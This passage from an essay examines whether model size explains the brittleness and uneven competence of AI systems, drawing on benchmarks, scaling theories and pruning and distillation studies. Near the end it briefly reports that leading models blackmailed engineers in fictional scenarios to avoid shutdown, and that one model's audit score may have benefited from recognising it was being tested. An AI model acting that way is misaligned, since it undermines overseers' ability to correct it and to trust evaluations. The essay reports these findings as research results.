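Small systems can do well too. Rudakov, Shock and Cowley (2025), in *Graph-Based Exploration for ARC-AGI-3 Interactive Reasoning Tasks*, wrote a program that maps the situations it has reached and systematically tries new actions. Without any training, it typically solved 30 of the 52 levels in an early version of ARC-AGI-3, far more than the leading language models of the time. Cognizant's *Small AI Model Reaches 76% on ARC-AGI 1* (2026) describes a network with only 75 million parameters that solved about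 76 per cent of the public puzzles in ARC-AGI-1. But it was designed for those puzzles and trained on nothing else, and it solved only about 17 per cent of ARC-AGI-2. Like Deep Blue, it is a narrow system, so its result shows that a high score on a test of generality doesn't make a system general.

Results on the first version of the benchmark are more direct evidence against relying on size alone. According to *ARC-AGI-3*, language models that answer without reasoning first still did poorly on it in March 2026, after years of growth in parameters and data. Scores rose sharply only when developers trained models to reason before answering. Size may still have been necessary, since *ARC-AGI-3* also reports that reasoning models work well only in fields their underlying model knows a lot about, and larger models generally know more.

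### Is there a line from narrow to general?

The philosophers Chilson and Schwitzgebel think there is no single line from narrow systems through human-level general intelligence to superintelligence, although people often describe AI as moving along one. They define intelligence as the capacity to use information to achieve goals in environments, and a system is more general if it can achieve a wider range of goals in a wider range of environments. But there are countless possible goals and environments, and no objective way to decide how much weight each should get. Two reasonable people could choose different weights and rank the same systems in opposite orders.

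Using humans as the standard doesn't settle how general a system is. We can't communicate with dolphins by echolocation, calculate a hundred digits of pi in our heads or do much in the deep sea. We seem general to ourselves partly because we judge by the tasks and places that suit us. Chilson and Schwitzgebel expect AI to remain a "strange intelligence", far better than people at some things and worse at others, without ever passing through a humanlike stage. Neither a silly mistake nor a high IQ test score therefore settles whether a system has general intelligence. IQ scores may correlate with many other abilities in people, but there is no guarantee that they do in machines.

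If models' scores on many benchmarks rise and fall together, a single number for this common factor can summarise the differences between those models quite well. It can't do the same for the differences between a model and a person, because their strengths follow different patterns.

Chilson and Schwitzgebel accept that chess programs are narrower than people on almost any plausible measure, so some systems can be compared without drawing a line between narrow and general. One model is clearly broader than another if it can do everything the other can and more. The GPT-3 experiments come close to showing that larger models are broader in this sense, since they did better on most kinds of task than smaller models trained on the same data. Newer models don't always meet this standard, even when their overall scores are much higher. Opus 5, for example, lost to its predecessor at one of Ning's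 games.

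## Uneven competence within a broad system

A model can handle a wide range of tasks and still be bad at some that people find easy. Such a model is broad, but its competence is uneven. A pocket calculator, by contrast, does very few things and does all of them well.

People often call uneven competence jaggedness. In *The Shape of AI* (One Useful Thing), Ethan Mollick says he and his co-authors coined "jagged frontier" in 2023. He asks how AI can be superhuman at diagnosing disease yet bad at fairly simple visual puzzles or at running a vending machine. Helen Toner, in *Taking Jaggedness Seriously*, describes a model that ran a small shop for Anthropic's employees. It sometimes made up the account customers should pay into, and sold metal objects at a loss because it hadn't looked up what they cost.

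The same failure can count as brittleness or unevenness, depending on how we divide up tasks. The Yale Review's *Jagged Intelligence* includes a problem where the solver must work out how many kiwis Oliver has. He picks 44 on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, but five of them are smaller than average. The answer is 190, because the size of the kiwis doesn't affect the total. A model that solves the problem only when size isn't mentioned is brittle if we count the two versions as one task, and uneven if we count them as two.

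### Profiles of recent models

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song et al., 2025) defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as AI that matches the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. It scores models out of 10 on each of ten abilities, which come from a theory that psychologists built on a century of human test results.

| Ability | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
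| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| Total | 27 | 57 |

The total score doubled, but three abilities didn't improve. Both models scored zero for long-term memory storage, which includes remembering the name of a person introduced the day before.

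Whether GPT-5's abilities are more even than GPT-4's depends on how evenness is measured. The spread of the ten scores (their standard deviation) rose from 2.7 points for GPT-4 to 3.1 for GPT-5. It fell from 99 to 55 per cent of the average score, but rose from 37 to 73 per cent of the average shortfall from full marks. GPT-5 has fewer weaknesses, and they are more concentrated in a few abilities.

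Model size can't explain the whole change. Ten of the 30 extra points came from processing images and sound, which the version of GPT-4 that Hendrycks and colleagues scored couldn't do.

In August 2026, Hendrycks and colleagues' website still listed scores for only these two models. Tests of newer models give conflicting results on how uneven they are. *AwarenessBench* (2026) compared language models with three groups of people on 13 cognitive functions. The models beat all three groups on nine functions but were weak at metacognition (monitoring one's own thinking). The gap between best and worst function averaged 45 points for the models and 9 for the human groups. However, if each group's score is an average over its members, individual members' strengths and weaknesses will partly cancel out, making people look more even than they are.

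*GIM* (2026), by contrast, found that models with high overall scores did well in nearly all of its seven categories. GPT 5.4 Pro's scores were especially even. But each problem in this test draws on several abilities and is categorized by only the main one, so a model's strengths can hide its weaknesses.

Mathur, Boscoboinik and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Jaggedness Unlocks Scientific Creativity*, asked models 155 open-ended scientific questions, such as how to detect a new fundamental force. Each model had to keep producing new ideas until it repeated itself or stopped making sense. Weaker models produced few ideas on any question, while the strongest produced a great many on some questions and very few on others. Some of this difference in spread is inevitable, because a model that averages three ideas can't fall far below its average. But the strongest models raised their averages largely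 by producing many more ideas on particular questions, and their worst results remained poor.

### Known points and the gaps between them

In *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence*, the economist Joshua Gans (2026) explains how average ability can rise while unevenness persists. He places all tasks along a line, with similar tasks close together. The AI system has the right answers at scattered points, with an average of λ per unit of length. It interpolates the answer to any other task by drawing a straight line between the known answers on either side.

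The right answers themselves wander randomly along the line, so the further a task is from a known point, the less that point reveals about it. For a task at *x*, between neighbouring known points *a* and *b*, the variance of the error is

$$\sigma^2(x) = \frac{(x-a)(b-x)}{b-a}$$

This is zero at each known point and largest halfway between two neighboring ones. At the midpoint, it is 1 × 1 / 2, or 0.5, for a gap 2 units wide and 4 × 4 / 8, or 2, for a gap 8 units wide. Its average over a gap is one sixth of the gap's width.

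Gans compares the known points to the supports of a bridge. Suppose the spans between supports are alternately 2 and 8 metres long. The average span is 5 metres, but somebody walking across spends only 20 per cent of the distance on short spans and 80 per cent on long ones. The average span under the walker's feet is therefore

$$0.2 \times 2 + 0.8 \times 8 = 6.8 \text{ metres}$$

A benchmark with one question for each gap between a system's areas of competence would make the system look more reliable than it is in use. It would give narrow and wide gaps equal weight, but most of the tasks users bring fall in the wide ones.

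Putting a new support in the middle of every span doubles the number of supports and halves the spans to 1 and 4 metres. The walker's average also halves, to 3.4 metres, but the walker still spends 80 per cent of the distance on spans four times as long as the others.

The same thing happens when the known points are scattered at random. The average gap that a user meets is

$$\frac{1 + \text{CV}^2}{\lambda}$$

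where CV, the coefficient of variation, is the standard deviation of the gap widths divided by their average. For randomly scattered points CV is 1, so users meet gaps twice as wide as the average one. Adding more random points raises λ but leaves CV at 1.

The result depends mainly on the assumption that new knowledge arrives without regard to where the gaps are, and much less on the exact error formula. For example, if errors grew with the square of the gap, halving every gap would cut every error to a quarter, and the proportions would again stay the same.

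Adding new knowledge to the widest gaps first would make the gaps more even. If the builder puts both new supports in the 8-metre span, dividing it into three equal parts, the spans become 2, 2.67, 2.67 and 2.67 metres. The walker's average is then 2.53 metres, close to the plain average of 2.5, so little of the unevenness remains. Developers do something similar when they look for a model's failures and collect training data on them. Gans shows that this kind of repair becomes more valuable, relative to adding knowledge at random, as coverage gets denser.

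Two of his other assumptions are also doubtful. He assumes knowledge is equally dense everywhere, but training data is much thinner on some subjects, so real gaps are probably more uneven than those in his model. He also assumes that users' tasks are spread evenly along the line. People may mostly ask about the subjects people write about most, and they would then encounter wide gaps less often than he predicts. λ can stand for more data or better search tools as well as more parameters, so his model doesn't isolate the effect of size.

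### Learning the most useful skills first

In Gans's model the gaps fall at random, but *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling* (Michaud, Liu and colleagues, 2023) proposes that they follow a pattern. It treats a network's knowledge as a collection of separate skills that the network either has or lacks. Some skills help with prediction far more often than others, and the network learns the most useful ones first. If every skill takes up the same number of parameters, a network ten times larger can hold ten times as many skills.

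Suppose there are a million skills, and the second most common comes up half as often as the first, the third a third as often, and so on. If a model learns them in that order, its coverage grows like this:

| Skills learned | Share of uses covered | Skills still missing |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 52% | 999,000 |
| 10,000 | 68% | 990,000 |
| 100,000 | 84% | 900,000 |

Each tenfold increase in the number of skills a model has learned adds 16 percentage points to the share of uses it can handle. This average rises smoothly because no single skill contributes much to it. The 1,001st skill adds only 0.007 points, but for anyone who needs that skill, the model goes from failing to succeeding. When the model can handle 84 per cent of uses, it still lacks nine-tenths of the skills. Two tasks that look alike to a person may depend on skills that appear in training text at very different rates, so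 the model may have one skill and lack the other.

More generally, if the *k*th skill comes up with a frequency proportional to *k*^−(α+1), the loss due to missing skills after *n* skills falls as

$$L_n - L_\infty \propto n^{-\alpha}$$

where *L*∞ is the loss that would remain if the network had every skill. This has the same form as the scaling law for model size, so the theory explains the law as the sum of many small jumps.

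Michaud and colleagues first tested this on an artificial dataset with 500 subtasks. In each subtask, the network received 100 zeros and ones and had to work out whether three particular digits included an odd or even number of ones. Some subtasks came up much more often than others. As the networks grew, they learned each subtask fairly suddenly, roughly from most to least common, while the average loss fell smoothly.

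The evidence from real language models is weaker. In the Pythia family, some predictions improved suddenly at a particular model size, but most improved gradually over several sizes. The gradual ones may each use several skills, or learning may not come in separate pieces at all. The researchers also took 10,000 correct predictions by the smallest Pythia model and grouped those that seemed to use the same mechanism. In one group, for instance, the model was continuing a sequence of numbers. The theory predicted that the sizes of the groups would follow a power law with an exponent of −1.08. The measured exponent was −1.24, with an uncertainty of at least 0.2, so the result fits the theory but would fit many others too.

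Skills may also build on one another, which the theory leaves out. *Neural Dynamics as the Composition of Quantized Units* (2026) cites evidence that language models learn component tasks before tasks that combine them. *Physics of Skill Learning* (2025) proposes a "Domino" model, in which a network starts learning the next skill when it finishes the previous one. The Domino model predicts that loss falls equally fast with model size and with training steps. This agrees better with published scaling laws than the original theory's prediction that loss falls faster with model size.

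If skills build on one another, a gap in a basic skill could cause failures in more advanced ones. *Where Does Jagged Competence Come From?* (2026) reports an experiment that trained a network on a task that depends on simpler facts about a board. The network learned these facts unevenly, which explained part, but not all, of its uneven performance on the task.

### Tasks on which larger models did worse

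On some tasks, larger models have done worse than smaller ones, a pattern called inverse scaling. The theory of Michaud and colleagues doesn't account for this, because in it a larger model can only gain skills. For *Inverse Scaling* (2023), McKenzie, Lyzhov and colleagues ran a public contest to find tasks that show the pattern, and collected 11. They suggest flaws in the training objective and data as causes. *Emergent inabilities?* (2023) gives the example of TruthfulQA, a test on which larger models were more likely to repeat popular misconceptions. Misconceptions are common in human writing, so a model can repeat them more often as it gets better at predicting text.

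Many of these trends reversed in larger models. *Inverse scaling can become U-shaped* (2022) tested models with up to 540 billion parameters on the contest's tasks, trained with five times as much compute as the largest in the original tests. On six of the 11 tasks, performance fell as models grew, then rose again past a certain size. It improved with size throughout on one task and still got worse on the other four.

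The proposed explanation is that these tasks contain an easier task that a model can perform instead of the intended one. For example, a two-option question might contain the word "not". A small model guesses, so it is right half the time. A medium-sized model processes everything except the "not", so it is nearly always wrong. A large model processes the whole question correctly. A developer who had tested only the small and medium-sized models would conclude that increasing size lowers accuracy. McKenzie and colleagues also mention tasks on which performance rises and then falls, so it isn't safe to extrapolate an improving trend either.

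Larger models still do worse than smaller ones on some problems, a pattern called inverse scaling. *Brevity Constraints Reverse Performance Hierarchies in Language Models* (2026) found 115 problems, out of 1,485, on which models with up to 10 billion parameters beat models with at least 70 billion. The small models got 66.1 per cent of these problems right and the large ones 41.5 per cent. The researchers selected the problems because the small models had done better on them, which partly explains the size of the gap. The large models did better than the small ones when the models had to answer briefly, which suggests that the large models could solve many of these problems but went wrong by saying too much.

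### Uneven training effort

Shu and Wei (2026), in *Artificial Jagged Intelligence as Uneven Optimization Energy Allocation*, attribute a model's uneven abilities to how it is trained. Each training step changes the parameters in whatever direction reduces the loss, which improves some abilities more than others. Abilities that do little to reduce the loss, such as planning far ahead, may hardly improve. On this theory, a larger model trained on the same narrow objective would be better overall but still uneven.

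Their main theorem is that concentrated effort must produce uneven gains. Within a single training step this is true by definition, because they measure an ability's share of the effort by how much the step changes that ability. Over a whole training run it doesn't follow. Suppose one ability gains two points per unit of effort and another gains one. If the first gets one unit and the second gets two, both gain two points, so uneven effort has produced even gains. The error in the proof is to infer a minimum difference between the abilities' gains from a minimum gain for each.

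The theory's predictions are more useful than its theorem. It predicts that the concentration of effort early in training should predict later unevenness better than parameter count does, and that adding a training objective for a neglected ability should revive it. Shu and Wei leave testing these predictions to future work. The second fits Lee and colleagues' experiment, in which a small Qwen3 model coped much better with distracting documents after training rewarded it for picking out useful information. But almost any theory would predict that training an ability improves it, so the first prediction would be the better test.

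### Whether the gaps will stop mattering

The Algorithmic Bridge's *The Shape of Artificial Intelligence* describes a common reply to concerns about this unevenness, which is that it will soon stop mattering because AI will be more than capable enough in every area. If even an AI's weakest ability exceeds what a job requires, it won't matter that its other abilities exceed the requirements by more. This has already happened in chess, where programs no longer benefit from human help.

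Gans's model supports the reply, even though its proportions never change. With randomly scattered points, the share of tasks that fall in gaps wider than *c* is

$$(1 + \lambda c)\,e^{-\lambda c}$$

Suppose a user can't tolerate gaps wider than 2 units. At a density of one point per unit, 41 per cent of tasks fall in such gaps. Doubling the density cuts this to 9 per cent, and doubling it again cuts it to 0.3 per cent. The widest gaps are still as wide relative to the others, but hardly any are wider than 2 units.

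The discrete-skills account is much less encouraging. Michaud and colleagues measured the scaling exponent α at 0.083 in the Pythia models. At that rate, halving the loss due to missing skills would take a model about 4,200 times larger. Rare skills would therefore stay missing for a long time unless developers deliberately trained models on them.

The weakest ability may also fail to improve, as with long-term memory storage from GPT-4 to GPT-5. This matters most for jobs that need many abilities at once. Suppose a job has ten steps, each relying on a different ability, and a model succeeds 99 per cent of the time at each of nine steps and 50 per cent of the time at the tenth. If failures are independent, it completes the job 46 per cent of the time. Perfecting the nine strong abilities would raise this only to 50 per cent, while raising the weak one to 99 per cent would bring it to 90 per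 cent. For this reason, *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) re-scores the profiles of GPT-4 and GPT-5 so that strengths can't make up for weaknesses.

In practice, strengths can sometimes compensate for weaknesses. Hendrycks and colleagues note that developers make up for missing long-term memory by giving models very long prompts, and for unreliable recall by letting them search. They regard these as workarounds that hide the weaknesses, and expect long prompts to fail on tasks that need days or weeks of accumulated context. Even so, a workaround can be very effective. Software that preserved GPT-6 Astra's reasoning between steps raised its score on ARC-AGI-3 without a larger network. Mathur and colleagues found that teams of different models, also without a larger network, produced more scientific ideas than any single model because their strengths lay in different areas.

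The reply also assumes the required level of ability stays the same. People give better models longer and harder jobs, so an ability that was good enough for last year's work may not be enough for this year's. Opponents can also deliberately look for gaps in a model's ability, as KataGo's opponents did at Go.

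## How much of the improvement is due to size

GPT-5 handles altered mathematics problems better than GPT-4o, and Claude Fable 5.2 does far better at unfamiliar games than Claude Opus 4.6. Neither comparison shows how much size contributed. Developers usually change the training data, the training method and how long a model can reason before answering between generations, and leading developers rarely publish their models' parameter counts. Isolating the effect of size requires comparing models that differ in size but are otherwise as similar as possible.

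### Families of different sizes

The most direct way to do this is to train several networks of one design on the same data. The Pythia models are such a family, which is why the mixed results of Howe and colleagues' attacks on them tell us more about size than most comparisons do. But nobody can change size and nothing else, because size, data and training compute are linked:

$$C \approx 6ND$$

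Here *C* is training compute, *N* is the number of parameters and *D* is the number of tokens in the training text. Training a model with 1 billion parameters on 20 billion tokens takes about 1.2 × 10^20 operations. Training a model with 10 billion parameters on the same text takes ten times as many. With the compute used for the smaller model, the larger one can be trained on only 2 billion tokens.

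Researchers comparing models of different sizes have to choose between giving them equal data and giving them equal compute. Equal data tests whether extra parameters help, while equal compute tests whether adding parameters is the best use of that compute. A larger model can easily do better in the first comparison and worse in the second. For example, one of Bartoldson's image classifiers beat a much larger one with the same compute because it had learned from more images.

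Models released as one product family can also differ in more than size. Alibaba trained the Qwen3 models with up to 14 billion parameters on the outputs of larger ones, while the 32-billion-parameter model went through reinforcement learning itself, according to the company's technical report (2025). This difference in training may explain some of the differences in robustness and consistency between small and large Qwen3 models, and could make size look more or less important than it is.

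### Removing parameters

Pruning reduces a network's size after training. Engineers set many of its weights to zero, usually the smallest ones, and often train it a little more. If the network still performs as well, it doesn't need those weights to do the task, though it may have needed them to learn it.

*What Do Compressed Deep Neural Networks Forget?* (Hooker et al., 2019) is the classic study of what networks lose when they are pruned. Two image classifiers trained in the same way will disagree about some pictures by chance, so Hooker and colleagues trained a group of them at each level of pruning. They counted a picture as affected by pruning if the label chosen most often by the pruned networks differed from the one chosen most often by the unpruned networks. Average accuracy held up well, but the damage fell disproportionately on rare and unusual pictures.

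Overall accuracy can hide a large loss on unusual pictures. Suppose 1 per cent of pictures are unusual, and pruning cuts accuracy on those from 60 to 30 per cent without affecting the others. Overall accuracy falls by only 0.3 percentage points. Parameters that look redundant on an ordinary test may therefore be the ones that make a network less brittle.

Language models can also keep some abilities after losing many of their weights. In *SparseGPT* (2023), Frantar and Alistarh removed up to 60 per cent of the weights from two models with about 175 billion parameters each, and the models predicted text almost as well as before. Jin and colleagues found in *The Cost of Down-Scaling Language Models* (2023) that removing more than about 30 per cent of the weights made models much worse at recalling facts from their training. But even after losing 60 to 70 per cent, the models could still largely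 use information in the prompt, such as by finding an answer in a long text or picking up a pattern from examples.

This is evidence against a simple version of premise 3, that increasing model size raises functional complexity. Many of the extra parameters seem to store more facts, which is more like enlarging a lookup table than adding operations. But remembering rare cases is useful too, and Hooker's results suggest that it helps keep a network from failing on them.

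### Small models taught by large ones

In distillation, a small network (the student) learns to reproduce the outputs of a large one (the teacher). If the student matches the teacher, this shows that a small network can hold the ability, but not that it could have learned it without the teacher, whose outputs contain much more guidance than the original data.

A student that matches its teacher on average may not be as robust, because most of the student's training examples are ordinary. Goldblum and colleagues tested this with image classifiers in *Adversarially Robust Distillation* (2020). Students trained only on unaltered pictures could inherit much of a teacher's resistance to attack, but only from some robust teachers. When distillation included attacked pictures, the students resisted attacks better than networks of the same design that had gone through ordinary adversarial training.

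So a small network can have at least some of the robustness of a large one. The evidence for language models is less direct. In tests by Lee and colleagues, Qwen3's 14-billion-parameter model, which learned from larger models, handled distracting documents about as well as the 32-billion-parameter one. The smallest Qwen3 models also learned from larger ones but were much more easily distracted, so there is probably a limit to how small a model trained this way can be and still be robust.

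### Equal compute in different years

Researchers can also hold model size or training compute fixed and let the methods change. If a 2025 model does better than a 2023 model matched in this way, size can't be the reason.

Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, used this idea to estimate how fast methods improve. They first combined 1,324 results from 179 models on 38 benchmarks into a single scale, on which a model scores 50 per cent on a benchmark when its capability equals the benchmark's difficulty. They then assumed that capability depends on training compute like this:

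$$\text{capability} = k \ln(\text{training compute}) + b$$

The constant *k* is how much extra compute helps, and *b* stands for the quality of the methods, including the training data. To find *k*, they compared models within each of three generations of Meta's Llama family, since models of one generation share a recipe. It averaged 0.168. Among leading models, *b* rose by 0.297 a year, so the compute needed to reach a given capability fell each year by a factor of

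$$e^{0.297/0.168} \approx 6$$

With these figures, ten times as much compute raises a model's capability by 0.39, and a year of improvements in methods raises it by about 0.3 with no extra compute. The capability of the leading models rose by 0.55 a year, so better methods would account for slightly more than half of the progress. Size would account for only part of the rest, because developers also use extra compute to train on more data.

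The estimate is very uncertain. Llama 2 gives a *k* of 0.20 and a fourfold gain in efficiency each year, while Llama 3.1 gives 0.12 and a twentyfold gain. Across the three generations, the gain could plausibly be anywhere from zero to fiftyfold, and methods could account for about a fifth to nine-tenths of the progress. The scale also measures average ability on benchmarks, so it can't show whether better methods made models less brittle.

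On the same scale, GPT-4o-mini, a small model from 2024, scores 1.66, slightly above the 1.60 of the original GPT-4, which was almost certainly far larger. But GPT-4o-mini may owe some of its ability to larger models through distillation. Ho and colleagues excluded distilled models from their efficiency estimate because the student's compute total doesn't include the teacher's training compute.

In *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, Patel and Han (2026) tried to separate "better methods" into better data and better training recipes. They trained small models on different combinations of public recipes and datasets, using one of each from every year between 2019 and 2025. At 10^19 operations, the newer data made training 12 times as efficient and the newer recipes 3.7 times. If the two gains multiply, that is about 44-fold over six years, or slightly less than twofold a year.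 This is much slower than the sixfold estimate, but Patel and Han studied only pretraining, tested their models mostly on fairly easy questions, and used a tiny fraction of the compute that leading models need.

The developers of the leading models have the best data on this, and Anthropic published some of it in December 2026. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) gives the pretraining loss of the company's models since 2023. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, thinks algorithmic progress has dominated the growth in capability in recent years. Most of the Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, used fewer than 10^26 operations in training, according to *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026). In early 2025, Anthropic said that Claude 3.7 Sonnet was also below that figure but that future models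 would be much bigger, in a message quoted by the programmer Simon Willison (2025).

Newer models may well be bigger. A budget of 10^26 operations can train a model with a trillion parameters on about 17 trillion tokens. Many networks also use a mixture-of-experts design, in which each token passes through only some of the parameters, so the total can grow without a matching increase in compute. Kaplan's figures are therefore good evidence that progress didn't depend on ever larger training runs, but weaker evidence that it didn't depend on larger models. He still regards compute as perhaps the most important resource in AI research, because developers need it for experiments, generating training data and reinforcement learning.

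### GPT-4.5

GPT-4.5, which OpenAI released in February 2025, comes closest to a public test of a much larger model without reasoning training. OpenAI described it as its largest chat model yet. Outside experts cited by Fortune (2025) thought it might have 4 or 5 trillion parameters, which would be above Mordecki's range for the largest networks. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑4.5* (2025) compares it with GPT-4o, its smaller predecessor, and with o3-mini, a small reasoning model.

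| Test | GPT-4o | GPT-4.5 | o3-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hard factual questions (SimpleQA) | 38.2% | 62.5% | 15% |
| Difficult science questions (GPQA) | 53.6% | 71.4% | 79.7% |
| Competition mathematics (AIME 2024) | 9.3% | 36.7% | 87.3% |
| Fixing faults in software (SWE-bench Verified) | 30.7% | 38.0% | 61.0% |
| Paid freelance programming (SWE-Lancer Diamond) | 23.3% | 32.6% | 10.8% |
| General knowledge in many languages (MMMLU) | 81.5% | 85.1% | 81.1% |

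GPT-4.5 beat GPT-4o on every test. Its lead was especially large in factual knowledge. *OpenAI's GPT-4.5 Goes Big* reports that it had 78 per cent accuracy on questions about people, compared with 28 per cent for GPT-4o. This fits the pruning results, in which factual recall declined first as models lost parameters. But GPT-4.5 also solved four times as many mathematics problems as GPT-4o, so its extra pretraining improved more than its factual knowledge.

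On those problems, o3-mini did more than twice as well as GPT-4.5, although it had far less knowledge. The two programming tests gave opposite results, which is a reason not to conclude that knowledge comes from size and skill from reasoning training.

GPT-4.5's gains can't all be attributed to size either, because OpenAI also increased the data and compute and improved the network's design and later training. None of these tests checks whether the model still answers correctly when the questions are altered, so GPT-4.5 may be more capable than GPT-4o without being less brittle.

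Kaplan's post lets readers compare the two approaches on one scale, Anthropic's version of an index based on the method of Ho and colleagues. GPT-4o, o1 and o3 have almost the same pretraining loss, between 0.902 and 0.904, but Faisal reports that they score 127, 142.5 and 149. GPT-4.5 has a lower loss of 0.876 and scores 137. Compared with GPT-4o, the larger pretraining run therefore added 10 points, while the changes that led to o3 added 22 with hardly any improvement in pretraining loss. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, attributes much of the 22-point gain to reinforcement learning. Reasoning models also use more computation to answer each question, which contributes to their scores.

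Ho and colleagues' original scale gives nearly the same proportions, with gains over GPT-4o of 0.32 for GPT-4.5 and 0.74 for o3. Scores also rose from 130 to 140 across Anthropic's Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet, although their pretraining losses were nearly identical.

Zvi Mowshowitz concludes from OpenAI's figures, in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, that apart from GPT-4.5, the company's progress from 2023 to late 2025 came almost entirely from training after pretraining. But Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) calculate in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* that OpenAI's pretraining loss has fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than it did from 2022 to 2025. Larger models could be the reason, but so could better data or algorithms. In *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, Raschka (2026) would like to see the loss plotted against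 training compute, which OpenAI hasn't published.

### Methods that work best on large models

People who think size matters most can reasonably reply that better methods may work only on models above a certain size, or work much better on them. In that case, size would have made the gains possible even if it didn't directly cause them.

*Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (Davidson, 2026) uses invented numbers to show how a method's benefit can depend on scale. A mixture-of-experts design might make training 1.1 times as efficient at 10^20 operations and 4 times as efficient at 10^25. Somebody who tested the design on small models would conclude that methods contribute little, but the same test on large models would suggest that they contribute a lot. The fourfold gain needs both the method and the scale, so there is no meaningful way to divide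 the credit between them. Ho and colleagues had too little data to check whether efficiency gains vary with scale, so they assumed that the gains are the same at every scale.

To test whether reasoning training helps a larger model more, researchers would need to train a small and a large model, each with and without it. OpenAI's models cover three of these four combinations. GPT-4o is the small model without reasoning training, GPT-4.5 is the large model without it, and o3 approximates GPT-4o with it. The fourth would be GPT-4.5 with the reasoning training that o3 received. If the gains from size and reasoning training were simply additive, this model would score 159 on Anthropic's index. A much higher score would show that reasoning training works better on a larger model.

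A comparison of four Claude models comes closer to a proper test, though of a different kind of training. Haiku 5.5, Sonnet 5.5, Opus 5.5 and Fable 5.2 started from progressively larger and stronger pretrained networks and went through the same round of later training. Automated audits then scored how often each one misbehaved. 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a Chinese report on Kaplan's post, lists scores of 3.19 for Haiku, 3.10 for Sonnet, 2.79 for Opus and 2.67 for Fable. Kaplan takes this decline as preliminary evidence that stronger pretrained models generalise better from training in how to behave. But Fable was also the most likely to recognise that it was being tested, which could have improved its score.

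Howe and colleagues found that larger models need fewer rounds of adversarial training, which supports the same conclusion and concerns brittleness directly. Raschka's account of training offers a plausible reason to expect such an effect. He describes pretraining as supplying knowledge and later training as giving the model access to it, so a model that knows little has little to gain access to. In *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026), Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, similarly regards most other techniques as ways of harnessing the intelligence that pretraining produces. GPT-4 could already use written reasoning productively, which encouraged OpenAI to develop models trained for it.

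However, a model doesn't need to be very large to benefit from reasoning training. On the scale of Ho and colleagues, the small reasoning model o1-mini scores 2.16, slightly above GPT-4.5's 2.09. A Qwen3 model with only 4 billion parameters became much harder to distract after it was rewarded for picking out useful information. But small models like these can't easily acquire broad knowledge. For example, o3-mini scores 15 per cent on factual questions.

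## Explanations other than size for the difference between machines and brains

Brains and artificial networks differ in much more than size. Language models learn from far more words than any child hears, and they usually stop learning before anyone uses them. Developers also train them to do well on tests. The models have no bodies and no evolutionary past. Any of these differences could cause brittleness or narrowness, and each leads to a different prediction about what will happen as models grow.

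### Learning from fewer examples

People seem to be much more sample-efficient than networks, meaning they learn more from a given number of examples. A child hears several million words a year, which at 5 million a year comes to 90 million by age 18. Alibaba's Qwen2.5 models learned from 18 trillion tokens, about 200,000 times as many.

Ilya Sutskever, who co-founded OpenAI and later started Safe Superintelligence, said in a November 2025 interview with Dwarkesh Patel that models "generalize dramatically worse than people" (*We're moving from the age of scaling to the age of research*). According to CTech, he also said that people learn from fewer examples and are more robust, even in areas like coding. Evolution can't have prepared anyone for coding, so this suggests people have a better general way of learning. *Highlights from Ilya Sutskever's November 2025 interview* (2025) reports his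 prediction that another hundredfold increase in scale would make a difference but wouldn't transform what AI can do.

If networks are brittle because they learn too little from each example, they should fail wherever examples are scarce. Larger models should then be less brittle to the extent that they learn more from each example. According to Gwern, one of the most universal findings about scaling is that larger models reduce their loss more per example, though nobody knows at what size this stops.

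One reply is that children have far more data than a word count implies, because they also see, hear and touch things. Gwern is unconvinced, because most sensory input is repetitive and the information in a picture is usually estimated to be equivalent to a few hundred or a few thousand tokens. People who are blind or deaf also often have normal fluid intelligence, the ability to solve unfamiliar problems, which would be surprising if the volume of sensory data were decisive.

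Children can also choose what to learn, and well-chosen examples can in theory teach much more than random ones. But children often choose badly. As a child, Gwern spent weeks running Mario into the first pit of a video game because he liked the sound effect.

A better reply is that the difference shrinks in direct comparisons. Gwern cites networks that learned from about as much data as a child gets, a comparison of AlphaZero's games against itself with all the games of human professionals, and a test in which language models had to learn to translate an unfamiliar language from a grammar book. The grammar-book test compares a model already trained on trillions of tokens with an adult who already knows a language. It suggests that a trained network can learn quickly, but it doesn't show that the network's earlier learning was efficient.

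Low sample efficiency is also more a description of the difference between people and networks than a cause of it. Something must make networks learn less from each example than people do, and most of the other explanations are attempts to identify that cause.

### Training for the test

A network learns whatever improves its score, which may not be what its developers intended. Enlarging image classifiers did little to stop shortcut learning, and the same may be true of language models. If the training objective causes the problem, a larger model with the same objective should get better at the same narrow task.

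Sutskever thinks this is happening with reinforcement learning. CTech reports that as good pretraining text runs out, companies design training tasks that can end up teaching models to do very well on evaluations. He compares such a model to a student who practises competitive programming for 10,000 hours and excels at it without becoming good at much else. The comparison suggests that narrow training can make people narrow too, despite their large brains.

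Alignment training, which aims to make a model behave as its developers intend, is a useful test because developers want its effects to carry over to every situation. Jack Lindsey of Anthropic's interpretability team wrote in December 2026 that alignment training often generalises poorly, and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. *AI Safety at the Frontier* describes an example. In fictional scenarios, leading models had blackmailed engineers to avoid being shut down. Training on similar scenarios suppressed the blackmail in the test but didn't reduce misbehaviour in separate audits.

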